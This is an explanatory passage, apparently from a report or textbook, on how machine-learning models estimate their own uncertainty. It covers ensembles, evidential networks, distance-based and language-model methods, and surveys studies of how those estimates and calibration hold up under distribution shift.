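A *deep ensemble* produces alternative forecasts by using several versions of the same network. The developer trains each version on the same data, with different random starting weights and usually a different order of examples, and averages their forecasts. For example, the ensemble might average five models' estimates of the probability that the object ahead of a car is solid.

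| | Five forecasts | Average | Total (bits) | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing | 55%, 58%, 60%, 62%, 65% | 60% | 0.971 | 0.9675 | 0.0035 |
| Split | 95%, 95%, 95%, 10%, 5% | 60% | 0.971 | 0.323 | 0.648 |

Both rows have the same total because they have the same average forecast. In the split row, each forecast of 95% or 5% has an entropy of 0.286 bits and the forecast of 10% has an entropy of 0.469 bits, for an average of 0.323 bits. The rest of the total is disagreement, which is almost 200 times larger than in the agreeing row.

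With a threshold of 2%, the car brakes either way. Alamri and colleagues point out that the meaning of the disagreement also depends on how the developer uses the ensemble. If the car will run only one of the five models, disagreement adds to the expected loss, because the developer may pick a bad one. If the car acts on the average of their forecasts, the developer doesn't have to choose a model, and the disagreement becomes part of the entropy of that single averaged forecast.

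Suppose all five models output a 1% probability that the object is solid, but it is solid. Because their estimates are identical, the disagreement is 0 and the car drives into the object.

### Errors that all the members share

Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, work out how much of a model's error an ensemble can reveal. Write *L̄* for the average prediction loss of the members, *L*<sub>ens</sub> for the loss of the combined ensemble, and *E* for the loss that would remain with perfect knowledge. Then

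$$\bar L - E = \underbrace{(\bar L - L_{\text{ens}})}_{\text{visible}} + \underbrace{(L_{\text{ens}} - E)}_{\text{invisible}}$$

Averaging the predictions of an ensemble's members cancels the errors on which they differ. Errors the members share remain in the average and don't show up as disagreement.

Both parts shrink as language models grow. The exponents that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues fitted to several families of models imply that making a model ten times larger cuts the visible part by 17% to 37% and the invisible part by 32% to 53%. A growing share of the error is therefore visible, which helps ensembles. How fast that share grows is less certain, because nobody knows *E* exactly and some plausible values give only a slight rise.

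Training a large language model several times is expensive, so developers often copy a partly trained model and continue training the copies separately. This saves money but removes much of the disagreement they want to measure. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimate that splitting off halfway through training loses about 63% of it. Copies that differed only in *LoRA adapters*, small sets of extra weights added late, disagreed even less, by a further factor of two to four. Rewarding the models for disagreeing didn't help much, because the extra disagreement came mainly from making each model worse.

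Jiménez and colleagues show where the invisible error goes when a network predicts a number along with its own noise level. Suppose the true average at some input is *f*, the network predicts *f̂*, and the noise has variance σ². The network learns its noise level from the size of its misses, and their average square is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-\hat f)^2\big] = \sigma^2 + (f-\hat f)^2$$

If the noise variance is 1 and every member's prediction misses the true average by 3, each member learns a variance of 10 (1 + 3²). The ensemble's estimate then counts a large error as noise. In one demonstration, an ensemble had to learn a curve whose left side wiggled rapidly and had almost no noise. The members all smoothed over the wiggles in the same way, so they reported high aleatoric and low epistemic uncertainty where the reverse was true. This will happen with a network too simple for its task, and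 also with a flexible network whose training penalises complicated solutions, as nearly all training does.

Deep ensembles also miss the uncertainty that comes from training on one particular sample of data. Their members all train on the same dataset, so their disagreement reflects only the randomness in training. To include the effect of sampling, Jiménez and colleagues drew 20 separate datasets from a simulated world and trained ten networks on each. Predictions varied more across these 200 networks than within a ten-member ensemble. The other methods they tested also underestimated the variation, including ensembles whose members train on resampled versions of one dataset. The researchers advise treating estimates of epistemic uncertainty as lower bounds in safety-critical work.

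### Disagreement that comes from the training procedure

Even that advice may be too generous, because disagreement can exceed the true ignorance by any amount in one of the two extremes of training that Young describes.

In one extreme case, the networks in an ensemble train on many versions of a problem and learn the best forecast across all of them. Young used the noisy form of the two-region world, where the best single forecast in region 1 is 50% and the true epistemic uncertainty stays at 0.53 bits throughout training. Better training brings every network's forecast closer to 50%, so the networks disagree less. In ten repeats with ensembles of eight small networks, the average disagreement fell from 0.33 bits early in training to 0.0005 bits at the end. If an ensemble had faithfully represented the possibilities, half its networks would have forecast 10% and half 90%.

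The opposite extreme is a network with more weights than data. Young took a linear model with 60 weights and 20 noiseless observations. The observations fix the weights in 20 directions and carry no information about the other 40. Gradient descent, the standard training method, never moves the weights in those 40 directions, so they keep their random starting values. The members then disagree about a new input *x* with variance

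$$\alpha^2 \lVert P x \rVert^2$$

where α is the scale of the starting values and *Px* is the part of the input that lies in the unobserved directions. If the agent's real uncertainty about each weight has scale τ, the correct answer is τ²‖*Px*‖². The ensemble is therefore wrong by a factor of (α/τ)². Doubling the starting values quadruples the reported ignorance without any change in the data. Ensembles of 256 members matched the formula with a median error of 1.9%, and gave the correct uncertainty only where α happened to equal τ.

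Most real ensembles fall between these extremes, and Young's theorems don't establish how far any particular one is from the truth. The known remedy in the second case is to draw the starting weights from the agent's actual prior and tie each member to its own draw, but practitioners seldom do this.

A small ensemble cannot express every combination of the two uncertainties, even if its members are faithful. If four of five models are certain that an object is a bag and the fifth gives it a 5% chance of being solid, the average chance is 1% and the total entropy is 0.081 bits, of which 0.057 are aleatoric and 0.024 epistemic. No other five forecasts with the same average give a higher epistemic figure. But if 99 of 100 models were certain of a bag and one was certain of a solid object, the average would again be 1% and all 0.081 bits would be epistemic.

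*Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) maps these impossible combinations. They occur only when the aleatoric figure is below 1/*N* bits for an ensemble of *N* members, or 0.2 bits for five. Most predictions from confident models fall in that range, and close to zero the aleatoric figure has to be larger than the epistemic one. Christensen and colleagues trained image classifiers with 4 to 41 million weights and found that the epistemic share of the total fell to about 20% in the largest, though adding ensemble members raised it. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that the visible share rose in larger models. The two results are compatible because Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured disagreement against the error above the noise floor, while Christensen and colleagues measured it against the total entropy.

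### Training a network to output its own spread

An *evidential* network is designed to produce a distribution over forecasts in one pass, with less computation than an ensemble. For the object on the road, it outputs two positive numbers, *a* and *b*, which define a distribution over the probability that the object is solid. The average forecast is *a*/(*a* + *b*), and the spread narrows as *a* + *b* grows. With *a* = *b* = 1, every probability is equally likely, as with the mystery coin. With *a* = *b* = 50, the distribution is concentrated around 50%, as with a coin known to be nearly fair.

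The difficulty is that training data contain outcomes and never probabilities. Suppose the training loss is the squared error averaged over the network's distribution. If that distribution has mean *m* and variance *v*, and the outcome *y* is 0 or 1, the loss is

$$(y-m)^2 + v$$

The variance *v* only adds to the loss. At a forecast of 50%, the loss is 0.333 for *a* = *b* = 1 and 0.252 for *a* = *b* = 50, whatever the object turns out to be. Training therefore rewards the network for reporting high confidence in its forecast, however little data it has seen. If the loss depends only on the average forecast, *v* has no effect on it, and training leaves *v* undetermined.

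Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, showed that the losses used to train a system to predict a distribution over probabilities do not reward it for reporting its ignorance faithfully. *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) concluded that no loss seems to do so, because an outcome is too far removed from such a distribution to test it, which would mean that any measure of ignorance needs a prior.

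Designers get a usable spread by adding a term to the loss that rewards it, and the strength of that term largely determines how much epistemic uncertainty the network reports. For this reason, Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) describe the estimates as relative, not absolute, in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), whose model predicts what users click on in ranked lists, accepts the objection but uses the method anyway. It argues that rewarding spread and stopping training early can keep the distribution from collapsing and leave a useful proxy for epistemic uncertainty.

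### Distance from the training data

Another family of methods ignores the forecast and measures how unusual the input is. The *Mahalanobis* method records the network's internal activations *h* for the training examples and computes their mean μ and covariance Σ for each class. The distance of a new input from a class is

$$d = \sqrt{(h-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu)}$$

In one dimension, this distance is the number of standard deviations from the mean. If the training values average 10 with a standard deviation of 2, a value of 16 is at distance 3.

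A distance measure would flag region 1 of Young's world because no training data come from there, but it would do the same if the two regions behaved identically. A car that has only seen white lorries may get a high score for a red one, although the colour makes no difference to whether it should brake. It is more dangerous when an unusual object gets a low score. A network trained to tell bags from solid objects may not represent what makes an object unusual, in which case the object sits close to familiar ones in *h*. Distance also can't reveal systematic errors on familiar inputs.

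An input's distance from the training data can also disagree with the Bayesian measure. Grünefeld and colleagues point out that a linear classifier cannot have high epistemic uncertainty far from its decision boundary, even when the input is far from all the training data.

A developer can detect systematic errors by collecting the network's losses on held-out cases and training a second model to predict the loss. This catches mistakes that every member of an ensemble would share. The predicted loss includes noise as well as ignorance, so *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes it as an upper bound on epistemic uncertainty. But the second model has to learn from cases with known answers, and in an unfamiliar situation its prediction is as much of an extrapolation as the original forecast.

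### Language models

A language model writes one *token* at a time, a token being a word or part of one, and assigns a probability to each. The probability of a whole answer is the product

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

The probability of a whole answer, the product of its token probabilities, is easy to compute but hard to interpret. Ten tokens at 90% each give 35%, and forty give 1.5%, so long answers look doubtful merely because they are long. Different wordings of the same answer, such as "10 cents" and "$0.10", also split its probability between them. The entropy over all possible answers cannot be computed exactly in practice, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10<sup>47</sup> ten-token sequences.

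*Semantic entropy* avoids counting differences in wording as uncertainty by sampling several answers and grouping them by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a second language model can judge. Suppose a model is asked what a ball costs if a bat and the ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more. Out of ten sampled answers, five are "10 cents", three are "$0.10" and two are "5 cents". Counted as strings, the answers have an entropy of 1.49 bits. Grouping by meaning merges "10 cents" and "$0.10", which leaves clusters of eight and two and an entropy of 0.72 bits.

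Suppose a model is asked what a ball costs if a bat and ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. If all ten sampled answers are "10 cents", the semantic entropy is 0, although the correct answer is 5 cents. Every sample comes from the same weights, so resampling measures how varied one model's answers are and can't show whether a differently trained model would answer differently. Some researchers probe for ignorance by putting the model's earlier answer into the prompt and checking whether the next answer changes. The idea is sound, since seeing one toss changes the forecast for a coin of unknown bias but not for a coin known to be fair. But *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) attributes the reported gains mainly to questions with several correct answers.

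A developer can also ask the model to state its confidence in words. A variant called *P(True)* shows the model its own answer alongside some alternatives and measures the probability it gives to "true". These methods can draw on anything the model has learned about its own limits, but nothing ensures that it reports its confidence honestly or accurately. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) found that models tend to pick one reading of an ambiguous question and answer it consistently, so both token probabilities and agreement among samples suggest confidence. With some models, confidence stated in words detected the ambiguity better. Questions with several right answers cause the opposite error, because the model's correct answers vary and so look uncertain.

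A *probe* estimates uncertainty from an earlier stage, the model's internal activations. It is a small classifier that learns from labelled examples to predict whether the answer will be right. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) argue in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* that activations carry at least as much information as anything computed from them, because each later step can lose information but cannot add any. The model turns activations into token probabilities, and the answers sampled from these are then grouped by meaning. They illustrate this with a small model whose sampled answers to a maths question agreed on a wrong result, while its activations lay near a direction associated with uncertainty. The weakness of probes is that they need labelled examples, so they can be trained only on the kinds of question for which someone had answers.

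Activations still contain only what one model has learned, so comparing models can add information about uncertainty. Hamidieh and colleagues sampled answers from five language models by different developers and measured how much less similar the answers were across models than within one. Among the 5% of answers on which a model was most self-consistent, the wrong ones showed clearly more disagreement across models than the right ones. The method works best when there is one right answer. A text can have many good summaries, so models can produce different ones without any being wrong. If all the models learned the same falsehood from similar data, their agreement is not evidence that the answer is correct.

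### Ranking cases with a flawed score

None of these scores can be taken as a measurement of ignorance, but a score of the wrong size can still put cases in the right order. In Young's formula, for example, an ensemble with too many weights for the data has a variance (α/τ)² times the correct one. This factor is the same for every input, so the ensemble still ranks inputs perfectly. This defence of the scores fails at the other extreme, where disagreement falls to almost nothing and may leave no usable order.

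Experiments moderately support using uncertainty scores to rank answers. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, Hamidieh and colleagues added cross-model disagreement to the usual consistency score. The AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o, and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is still close to guessing. On HotpotQA, where questions require combining several documents, they measured the average accuracy of five smaller models on the 80% of questions with the lowest uncertainty scores. Accuracy rose from 66.2% with consistency alone to 69.2% with the combined score. On TruthfulQA, which targets popular misconceptions, it fell from 75% to 73%.

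Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested how well different uncertainty scores ranked passages of text by a model's avoidable error. In the larger public models, ensemble disagreement did better than a single model's entropy or a probe. They had to estimate the avoidable error from a bigger reference model, so they could not detect any mistake it shared with the smaller ones.

Which score ranks best depends on the questions. Grünefeld and colleagues compared several on four open language models:

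| AUROC for correct answers | TriviaQA (factual recall) | TruthfulQA (misconceptions) |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Gradient score, epistemic only | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Gradient score plus aleatoric estimate | 0.61 | 0.63 |

P(True), a model's judgement of whether its own answer is correct, performs best on trivia but loses that lead on misconceptions, where the judgement is likely to repeat the mistake. The epistemic score is near chance on trivia. A model can hold a wrong answer so firmly that small changes to its weights don't expose the error.

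An agent that can send the riskiest 5% of its actions to a person only needs to rank them by risk. The car needs an actual probability, because its decision depends on whether that probability is above or below 2%. Any agent that acts on a score alone needs a cut-off. Developers can choose one from past cases with known outcomes, but it may not transfer even to another model. When Grünefeld and colleagues trained a classifier on the scores of three of their models and applied it to the fourth, it predicted which answers were correct no better than chance, and sometimes worse.

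## What unfamiliar situations do to the estimates

A cut-off that a developer chose using past cases works only if new cases resemble them. But an agent that acts on its own uncertainty relies on the estimate most when a situation is unlike any it has encountered. How the estimate fails then depends on which part of the decision is new: the observation *o*, the state *s*, the forecast *p*(*s* | *o*) or the loss ℓ(*s*, *a*).

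| What is new | Example | What changes | Can a detector of unusual inputs notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs, under old rules (*covariate shift*) | Snow blurs the camera images | Images that were rare in training become common | Often |
| Rules, for old inputs (*conditional shift*) | In a new district, sacks that look empty are full of rubble | The same image goes with a different probability of a solid object | No, if the images are the same |
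| A kind of thing (*semantic shift*) | A fallen power line lies across the road | The true state is missing from the car's list | Only if the network represents what sets the thing apart |
| A combination of familiar things | A lorry ahead is carrying traffic lights | Each part is common but the arrangement is not | Only if it scores the arrangement as well as the parts |
| The stakes | The car is carrying a patient with a spinal injury | The losses | No, because the road looks the same |

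A change in the stakes can lead to a bad decision even when the forecast is accurate. If a car is carrying a patient whom hard braking could injure, the loss from braking might rise from 2 to 20. A car that kept its old threshold would still brake for an object with a 10% chance of being solid, even though the expected loss would be 20 for braking and 10 for continuing.

### Novel is not the same as dangerous

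Novelty is not a good alarm for danger, even though the two may go together on average. An alarm based on novelty could go off for a harmless car in a colour that no manufacturer has used before, and miss a familiar bend that ices over every January and can kill.

Suppose a car meets 10,000 scenes, of which 400 are novel. One in 40 novel scenes is dangerous, compared with one in 240 familiar scenes, so a novel scene is six times as likely to be dangerous. That gives 10 dangerous novel scenes and 40 dangerous familiar ones. A perfect novelty detector would flag only 10 of the 50 dangerous scenes and would raise 390 false alarms.

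The unfamiliarity of a situation is better evidence about how reliable a risk estimate is than about how large the risk is. If a self-driving car estimates a 1% chance that an object is solid, but the object is unlike anything in its training data, that estimate is less reliable, and the true chance could be higher or lower.

### What a novelty detector measures

Researchers call noticing unusual inputs *out-of-distribution detection*. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the popular detectors don't measure novelty either. Most of them reuse a classifier trained to tell familiar categories apart. Some measure how far its internal activations are from those of the training examples, and others measure how uncertain its label is. Neither quantity shows whether the input came from a different source. Training a classifier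 to tell cats from dogs doesn't require it to learn what distinguishes an aeroplane from both. If an aeroplane has some feature that separates cats from dogs, the classifier may label it as one or the other with high confidence.

Li and colleagues trained a network on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then tested it on pictures of dogs. The Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. Training had not required the network to tell dogs from cats, so its activations for the two overlapped.

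A better distance measure would not have solved this. Li and colleagues also tested four networks trained on a much larger set of photographs. They trained a linear classifier on the networks' activations for both familiar and unfamiliar images, an advantage no real detector has, and it still could not fully separate the harder sets of unfamiliar images from the familiar ones. Activations irrelevant to the comparison also made the distance less reliable. Keeping only the most useful directions raised its AUROC by more than ten percentage points on average. But directions that helped with one set of unfamiliar images made the detector worse on others, so a designer would have to know in advance which unfamiliar images to expect.

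Scores based on the classifier's confidence wrongly flag familiar images that are ambiguous and pass unfamiliar images that the classifier labels confidently. Li and colleagues also examined ensembles, larger models, training on examples of outliers and adding an "unseen" category, and found that none of these removed the mismatch between confidence and familiarity.

Of those errors, only a confident label on an unfamiliar image is a serious problem for an agent, and the criticism holds there. Flagging an ambiguous but familiar image is a false alarm for a novelty detector, but the warning is still useful because the agent does risk misreading the image. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the detectors sometimes do reasonably well on benchmarks, so their alarms are worth having. When a detector raises no alarm, that is weak evidence that the situation is familiar, and weaker evidence that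 it is safe.

### Two worlds with the same past

Better detectors would not remove a more basic limit, which follows from a short argument.

1. Two possible worlds, A and B, agree on everything the agent has observed so far. They differ in how risky an action is at some new input.
2. An estimator computes its output from past observations, the new input and whatever its designers built into it.
3. All of these are the same in A and B, so the output is the same.
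4. The true risk is different in A and B, so the output is wrong in at least one of them.

The size of the error follows from the triangle inequality. Write *r*<sub>A</sub> and *r*<sub>B</sub> for the true risks and *r̂* for the estimate. Then

$$|\hat r - r_A| + |\hat r - r_B| \ge |r_A - r_B|$$

so in at least one world the estimate is off by half the difference or more. Suppose that objects of a new kind are always solid in A and never solid in B. An estimate of 50% is wrong by 50 percentage points in both worlds, and any other estimate is further off in one of them. Young's car, whose dry-road data could not show whether its brakes would hold on ice, is in this position.

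*Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025) reports similar results for several kinds of classifier trained on artificial data with known probabilities. The classifiers were reasonably well calibrated for most test cases, but far from the training data they were calibrated only if the true probabilities happened to match the algorithm's extrapolation. More training data reduced the scatter of the estimates, but some estimates far from the training data still missed the true frequencies.

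Despite this argument, an estimator can still answer "somewhere between 0 and 100%". That answer is correct in both worlds, and an agent that can stop without much loss can act on it. But it is hard to know when to give that answer. A camera never delivers exactly the same image twice, so for every image the car will receive, there are two possible worlds with the same past data but different outcomes for that image. An estimator that gave this answer whenever two such worlds were possible would always give it, and the car would never move. To give it for only some images, the estimator needs an assumption about which differences between images matter, and past data alone cannot supply one.

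One method tested in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026), the *Gaussian process*, widens its prediction intervals as an input gets further from the training data. A setting called the kernel determines how fast they widen. Lawal and colleagues used the method to predict the wear of a ship's turbine at higher speeds than any in the training data. With the default kernel, the 95% intervals contained every true value, but they were twice as wide as the whole range of values in the dataset, which the researchers call correct but useless. With kernels that did better on the familiar speeds, the intervals were narrower but contained only 80% of the true values. On data about heating buildings, choosing kernels in the same way raised the share of true values inside the intervals from 8% to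 48%. The intervals widened in every case, but the familiar data could not show how wide they needed to be.

The second reply is that new situations are seldom entirely new, and similarity links them to old ones. Estimators already depend on this. *JUCAL* (2026), which presents a method for calibrating ensembles, notes that models infer noise from varying labels on nearly identical inputs. This makes sense if the true probabilities don't change much between such inputs. The assumption can be made exact. If the risk changes by at most *K* for each unit of distance between inputs, then at distance *d* from an input *x* with known risk,

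$$|r(x') - r(x)| \le K d$$

Suppose the risk at a familiar input is 1% and *K* is 2 percentage points. Half a unit away, the risk is at most 2%, so the car can continue. Three units away, it could be as high as 7%, and the car should brake unless it has better information.

This assumption rules out many pairs of worlds that agree on the past but differ greatly at the new input. But someone has to choose *K* and the measure of distance. Black ice looks like a wet road, and a full sack can look like an empty one. In such cases, nearly identical images correspond to very different risks, so the bound is false.

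A neural network's built-in way of extrapolating can even make an ensemble agree more as the input becomes stranger. *JUCAL* shows how. A classifier first computes a raw score *z*, called a *logit*, and then turns it into a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Suppose three models have logits of 2, 4 and 6, which give probabilities of 88.1%, 98.2% and 99.8%. Further from the data, the logits may double to 4, 8 and 12, which give probabilities of 98.2%, 99.97% and 99.999%. The logits are now twice as far apart, but the spread of the probabilities has fallen from 12 percentage points to 2. *JUCAL* rescales the disagreement to counteract this, but the amount of rescaling in a region without data is again an assumption.

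Broad pretraining strengthens the reply from similarity. The training data of a model that has learned from much of the internet may include snow, rubble sacks and fallen power lines, even if no car in the fleet has encountered them. The more the agent has observed, the fewer possible worlds are consistent with all its observations, so the first premise applies to fewer situations.

Experiments partly support this reply. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) found that classifiers fine-tuned from large pretrained models were consistently better calibrated than classifiers trained from scratch, on both familiar and shifted images. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) found a case where more relevant pretraining didn't help. It compared eight models pretrained on satellite or aerial images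 with seven pretrained on ordinary photographs, testing them all on satellite images with simulated cloud, sensor noise or motion blur, each at five levels of severity. The first group was no more accurate under these conditions and had a larger average calibration error at every level of every distortion.

Their internal activations also changed less when an image deteriorated, so the final classifier may have received little signal that would lower its confidence. Lehmann and colleagues present this as a hypothesis because the two groups also differed in design and size, and one of the satellite-trained models was not overconfident even though its activations changed little.

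Neither reply refutes the indistinguishability argument, but the argument only rules out guarantees based only on past data. It doesn't establish how often estimates fail under the shifts that occur in practice.

### Distorted photographs and new hospitals

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, ran the first large comparison of uncertainty methods. They trained image classifiers on clean photographs and tested them on 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five intensities each. Accuracy and calibration both got worse as the distortion grew. Ensembles performed best under strong distortion. Most of their benefit came from the first five members, and doubling the size of a single network gave no such improvement. They also tested classifiers trained on handwritten digits on images that contained no digits, and most methods labelled these images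 with high confidence.

Newer classifiers behave differently. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three recent designs with three older ones on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand categories, and on 97 shifted datasets derived from it. On familiar photographs, the recent models were right more often than their confidence scores implied. One of them, ConvNeXt, was 86% accurate but had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 9.4 percentage points, compared with 3.8 for a less accurate older model.

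The recent models' calibration often improved under shift. On a newly collected set of test photographs, their ECE fell by 2.2 to 3.7 points, while that of the older models rose by 1.6 to 5.1. The improvement was partly accidental. Shift lowers a model's accuracy more than its confidence. In models that started out underconfident, this partly offset the original error, but it may not do so under a different shift.

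Artificial distortions may also represent real changes poorly. Roschewitz and colleagues therefore trained 420 models on eight tasks with realistic shifts, including new hospital scanners, different ways of staining tissue and wildlife cameras in new places. Ensembles and pretrained models gave the best calibration, especially when combined. Methods designed to handle shifts did not always beat simpler ones.

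Single models improved most when a few images unrelated to the task, such as pictures of textures, were included in adjusting the model's confidence. With ensembles, this step worsened the trade-off between calibration on familiar images and on shifted ones, and adjusting each member separately before averaging worked best. Gains under shift often came with worse calibration on familiar images, so a developer has to decide how much each matters.

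Changing the training can reduce this trade-off. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that removes fine detail from some training images, on the theory that shifts mostly alter fine detail and that networks rely on it too much. The method also removes any part of a training step that would worsen calibration on the original images. On a set of tissue images, it reduced calibration error by 40% without using any data from the new conditions. But it still assumes that mostly fine detail will change, so it would not prepare a car for full sacks that look empty.

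### When recalibration backfires

Developers usually correct miscalibration after training. *Temperature scaling*, the most common method, divides every logit by a number *T* that gives the best fit on held-out familiar data. With *T* = 2, a logit of 4 becomes 2, which lowers the confidence from 98% to 88%. A *T* below 1 raises confidence.

Temperature scaling works very well on familiar photographs, where it reduced ConvNeXt's ECE from 9.4 points to 1.6. Under severe distortion, it can be worse than no recalibration. In experiments by Hekler and colleagues, it left the ECE of EVA, a recent model, 1.8 points higher than no recalibration did at the fourth level of severity and 3.4 points higher at the fifth. The three more elaborate methods they tried also did worse than no recalibration at those levels.

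For example, suppose a model's confidence is 75% but it is right 85% of the time. Recalibration raises its confidence to 85%. If the images then deteriorate and accuracy falls to 70%, the recalibrated confidence is 15 percentage points too high, while the original would have been only 5 points too high.

Recalibration has had more success in self-driving perception. In *Query2Uncertainty*, Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) tested two detectors that locate cars, pedestrians and other objects in three dimensions, one using cameras and the other using lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. They corrupted the sensor data in ten ways at three levels of severity, and in a separate test trained a camera detector in Boston and ran it in Singapore. The table gives the average calibration error in percentage points. The standard correction fits a curve from stated confidence to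 observed frequency for each class of object. The density-aware version also accounts for how typical the object's internal representation is of the training data.

| | Camera, familiar | Camera, corrupted | Camera, Boston to Singapore | Lidar, familiar | Lidar, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 8.6 | 13.0 | 10.1 | 15.5 | 22.5 |
| Standard correction | 3.0 | 7.4 | 5.1 | 1.9 | 7.1 |
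| Density-aware correction | 3.0 | 7.2 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 6.9 |

Corruption more than doubled the error of the corrected detectors, but they remained much better than the uncorrected ones. These figures cover only the objects a detector reported. If it misses a pedestrian, there is no confidence to check, so the miss doesn't enter the average.

Shift's tendency to make models overconfident could explain both sets of results. A correction that lowers confidence should still help under shift, and one that raises confidence should hurt. The 3D detectors were overconfident to begin with, and EVA was underconfident. The satellite models of Lehmann and colleagues were close to calibrated on clear images, so they needed little correction. Under moderate cloud, the satellite-trained ones had an average ECE of 40.3 points with temperature scaling and 40.0 without it. A developer who expects unfamiliar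 conditions therefore has some reason not to correct an underconfident model.

A correction to a language model's confidence can become less accurate when only the type of question changes. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) calibrated up to nine reasoning models on one dataset and tested them on another. In its main method, a model answers each practice question twice, and a small predictor learns from the model's activations whether the two answers will agree. The predicted chance of agreement, after recalibration, becomes the stated confidence. A simpler variant recalibrates the model's token probabilities in the same way. The table gives the average ECE in percentage points.

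| | Maths, same dataset | Maths, other dataset | General questions, same dataset | General questions, other dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw token probabilities | 10.2 | 10.1 | 29.3 | 29.0 |
| Recalibrated token probabilities | 4.5 | 14.0 | 9.4 | 18.0 |
| Learned score | 4.6 | 9.5 | 11.9 | 15.7 |
| Agreement among 100 answers | 3.7 | 3.5 | 14.4 | 14.1 |

Recalibrating token probabilities cut their error by more than half on the maths dataset used to fit the correction, but raised it on the other maths dataset. Zollo and colleagues suggest that the link between token probability and agreement differs between datasets. The learned score kept most of its advantage on general questions but only a small one in maths. It did better across languages, with an error of 7.6 points compared with 13.5 for raw token probabilities. Sampling 100 answers and counting how many agree needs no fitting,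 so there is no correction to transfer, but it is far too slow for most agents. The experiment tested only whether a correction transfers, and the questions may have been familiar to the models. Judging a question unlike anything in training is a harder problem.

### Hotter days, faster ships and the first winter

Predictions of quantities such as strength or temperature need a different test. A 95% prediction interval should contain the true value 95% of the time, and its coverage is how often it actually does. Lawal and colleagues tested 12 methods on seven engineering datasets, with three levels of shift between training and test conditions. At the mildest level, the conditions were the same. At the middle level, they overlapped but in different proportions. At the most severe level, the training data contained little or nothing from the test conditions. For example, a model had to predict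 the strength of concrete older than any it had seen, or the output of a power plant on hotter days.

Under familiar conditions, average coverage ranged from 81% to 96%, depending on the method. Under the hardest shift, it fell to between 40% and 75% for the 11 methods that always gave an interval. The twelfth usually gave none. On the five datasets with inputs beyond the training range, average coverage was only 46%.

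Models built from decision trees failed on the heating data because they predict a constant value beyond the range of their training data. Buildings with more glass need more heating, and the models were trained on buildings with 25% glazing or less, then tested at 40%. Two of the tree-based models predicted an average of 22.8 units, the figure they had learned for 25% glazing, when the true average was 25.4. The tree-based methods' intervals did not shift either, and contained only 2% to 4% of the true values. An ensemble of neural networks continued the trend and predicted 24.5.

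The other two datasets kept roughly the same inputs but changed how those inputs related to the outcome. One involved jet engines with a new type of fault, and the other an air-quality sensor in its first winter. Average coverage was 81%, so these changes reduced coverage less than the new inputs did. They were also harder to notice. On any single measurement, at most 1.6% of the winter readings lay outside the earlier range, but cold weather and an ageing sensor had changed what the readings meant. From December to March, the Gaussian process's monthly coverage was 69% to 74%. On held-out data from before December, all four methods that Lawal and colleagues tracked month by month had covered 93% to 97%, with no sign of the later drop.

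### Do the best methods stay the best?

Ensembles have the best record on photographs but do less well on some other tasks. For 3D detection, an ensemble of six was slightly worse calibrated than one uncorrected detector, even on familiar scenes. Beemelmanns and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of merging the members' boxes when many small objects stand close together. On satellite images, ensembles helped a little under moderate cloud, but under heavy cloud they made calibration worse for one model. Each ensemble consisted of five small classifiers on top of the same pretrained model, so its members shared whatever errors that model made. In the engineering study, the ensemble's coverage under the hardest shift was 60%, near the middle of the methods tested. A Gaussian process with an extra calibration step had the highest coverage, at 75%, but its intervals were on average two-thirds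 as wide as the whole range of values.

No method had the best interval score, which penalises both wide intervals and intervals that miss the true value, on more than two of the seven engineering datasets. Lawal and colleagues detected no consistent ranking of the methods under the hardest shift, though seven datasets may be too few to reveal a modest one. The preferred model design also varies between fields. On four medical image datasets, Hekler and colleagues found that older-style convolutional networks were better calibrated than transformers, regardless of the models' generation.

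Testing on familiar data is a poor way of choosing a method for unfamiliar conditions. Lawal and colleagues tuned their methods on familiar data and compared the improvement there with the improvement on other data. The rank correlation was 0.33 for new cases of the same kind, 0.40 under mild shift and 0.04 under the hardest shift. Lehmann and colleagues ranked their 16 models by calibration on clear images and again under moderate cloud. Kendall's τ between the two rankings, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.07.

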